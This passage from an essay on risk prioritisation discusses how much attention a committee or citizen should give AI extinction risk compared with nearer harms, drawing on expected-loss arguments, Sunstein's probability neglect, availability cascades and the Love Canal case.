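Small efforts achieve nothing on some problems. A committee may need weeks of technical briefings before it can write a useful rule about advanced AI. The next table shows the best split if time spent on extinction achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, after which its benefit follows the formula.

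| Hours needed before work on extinction helps | Hours on fraud | Hours on extinction | Total benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threshold | 75 | 25 | 16.2 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 16.1 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 15.2 |
| 80 | 100 | 0 | 13.8 |

If the threshold is 30 hours, the committee should spend a little more time on extinction than before, and if it is 80 hours, it should spend none. Spending 25 hours would be a waste in either case. A legislature that holds one hearing a year on extinction to show that it takes the subject seriously may be making this mistake.

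### Objections to expected-loss reasoning

If the stakes are high enough, expected-loss reasoning can give one danger priority over every other concern. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value because they protect humanity's whole future. If that future could contain ten million billion people, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth ten million lives and would take priority over any hospital. Yet nobody could tell whether the project had lowered the chance by that much or not at all. In the committee's formula, raising the weight of extinction from 1 to a million would leave about one second a year for fraud.

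Shulman and Thornley agree that this argument "overshoots". Following it could require a government to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove that government. They reply that the case for precautions doesn't depend on counting future generations. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk is worth eight lives, and a hospital can easily save more. The precautions on their list still pass a cost-benefit test, because about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

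This addresses the enormous stakes but not the speculative probabilities. Shulman and Thornley say their estimates needn't be accurate as long as the risks exceed some low value. That is more convincing for nuclear war, which has a record of false alarms, than for AI, where they admit the estimates are the most speculative. But a government that refuses to guess and takes no precautions is still acting as if the probability were close to zero.

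Another objection is that known victims have a claim on us that possible victims lack. When miners are trapped underground, few people think the rescuers should first work out whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. If biased software has wrongly marked a defendant as dangerous, he has a further claim, because the court is treating him unjustly and owes him a remedy, however many people are at risk from something else.

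But most of the people whom a catastrophe in the next decade would kill are alive now, including Joan. The remaining difference is that the defendant is certainly suffering harm, while Joan only might. This gives a government good reason to set aside some time for people it is wronging, even if a formula would assign them none. It doesn't justify spending all its time on them, since the miners who will be trapped next year are real people too, even though we can't yet identify them.

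The objection that fits Joan best is that she has almost no influence. Economists call it rational inattention when someone ignores information because using it would take more effort than it is worth. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), describes a similar reason for ignoring public questions. A citizen with "one voice and one vote" has little to gain from learning the truth about a policy that millions of others will decide. But if all citizens reason this way, no one prepares for the catastrophe.

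Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that one person can sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, but a regulator shouldn't, because if 200 million people face that risk, about 400 will die. A society can therefore leave most of the thinking about such dangers to people whose job it is. If 250 million Americans each spent an hour a year thinking about extinction, that would equal the yearly work of about 125,000 full-time staff, and most of it would achieve nothing. A much smaller number of people with training and authority could do more.

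Politicians may not pay for those people unless some voters ask them to. Joan also has a reason to care about more than her own safety. With the invented numbers used earlier, her letter would barely change her own chance of survival but would save 40 lives on average. She can reasonably ignore extinction in most weeks, as long as she would think about it when she had a chance to do something useful.

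### Too much fear

People can also give a danger far more attention than it deserves. Sunstein calls it "probability neglect" when people with strong feelings about a bad outcome focus on how bad it is and hardly consider how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

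| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as to avoid an unlikely one.

Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the same increase raised the average only from $133 to $241. He had predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant.

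The theory behind the shock experiment is also less secure because another experiment based on it failed to replicate. In the same paper, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction. This doesn't refute the shock result, which came from a different experiment.

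Even without strong feelings, people have trouble telling small probabilities apart. In a study that Sunstein describes, people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. People can also treat a small risk as zero. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1%.

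Probability neglect can therefore produce either panic or indifference. Sunstein suggests in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that reminding people of times when things went wrong can cure neglect of a danger. Perhaps it can, but someone frightened by a vivid story about extinction may be equally frightened whether the chance is 10% or one in a million, even though the expected losses differ by a factor of 100,000.

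### Love Canal

Fear of this kind can spread through an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. According to Kuran and Sunstein, some people repeat the claim because they assume that other people know something, while others privately doubt it but go along to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs".

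Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an old canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby, read these stories and went door to door to organise protests.

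That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the state agreed to move 239 families. Some scientists soon said people were exaggerating the danger, but anyone who questioned the alarming reports risked fierce criticism. The governor was running for re-election, and residents shouted at him that he was killing their children. In 1980 somebody leaked a study that found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page before other scientists had reviewed it. Residents then held two federal officials hostage. The next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

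Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody had proved the waste was a significant danger to anyone, and that governments could have saved far more lives by spending the money on reducing smoking or improving diets. Smoking was killing about 400,000 Americans a year.

Later research makes the danger look less negligible. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) compared the death rate of 6,181 former residents with state and county rates, and found no overall difference between 1979 and 1996. But *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (Clapp, 2009) pointed out that the residents were still fairly young in 1996 and that nobody had measured their exposure before 1978. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) found that babies born there before the relocation were significantly more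 likely to be premature than others in the state, though this comparison can't show that the chemicals were the cause.

*Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) also provides some evidence about the wider programme that the panic helped to create. It compared births within two kilometres of waste sites with births slightly further away, before and after each cleanup. Living near a site before its cleanup was associated with a 20 to 25% higher risk of birth defects. Kuran and Sunstein may still be right that anti-smoking campaigns would have saved more lives for the same money. Even so, while the residents' fear spread faster than the evidence, they had better grounds for it than Kuran and Sunstein's account suggests.

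Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems that people have ignored for years. They include the struggle for Black civil rights among their examples of cascades. A belief that there is nothing to worry about can spread in the same way, as it did among the students in the smoke-filled room.

The two also want to protect officials from sudden public demands, partly by having them rely more on cost-benefit analysis. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, object to Sunstein's later version of this proposal. They argue that the fears he calls irrational express people's ideas of a good society, and that leaving decisions to experts cuts the law off from those ideas. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that judging facts by one's cultural outlook is itself a result of limited rationality.

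Both have a point when the subject is nuclear power, since people may oppose it partly because they don't want large corporations to run their energy supply. The chance that AI will kill everyone is a question of fact, and people's values can't settle it. But values matter in deciding who should pay to reduce that chance, and experts have no special authority on that.

### Checking one's own ranking

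Joan can't calculate the right amount of attention to give extinction, but she can check whether irrelevant things are influencing her. She could imagine that an AI system had killed everyone in a small city thirty years ago, and that the chance of extinction was still one in ten. She has to hold the odds fixed because a real disaster would normally change her estimate of them. If she would then rank extinction higher, its current low rank is partly due to the lack of a memorable example. Someone who thinks about extinction all day could check for the opposite bias by imagining the same odds for a danger that has never appeared in a film, such as a crop disease.

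She could also ask whether she would start to worry if everyone at the bus depot discussed extinction over lunch but knew no more about AI than they do now. If so, she is probably taking their present silence as reassurance. A researcher whose friends all expect AI to kill them could imagine instead having friends who never mention it. But if friends have evidence of their own, their views deserve some weight.

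A person can check for probability neglect by imagining different odds of extinction while keeping everything else the same. If she would be just as preoccupied at one in a million as at one in ten, she isn't responding to the odds. The same is true if she would ignore the danger even at one in two. People often mispredict their own reactions, so this test isn't conclusive.

Joan might find that she would worry more about AI if her colleagues did. She could still be right to spend this week on the buses, because she can't think of anything useful to do about AI in a spare hour. That could change before an election, when she could use the hour to find out which candidates have a plan for AI.
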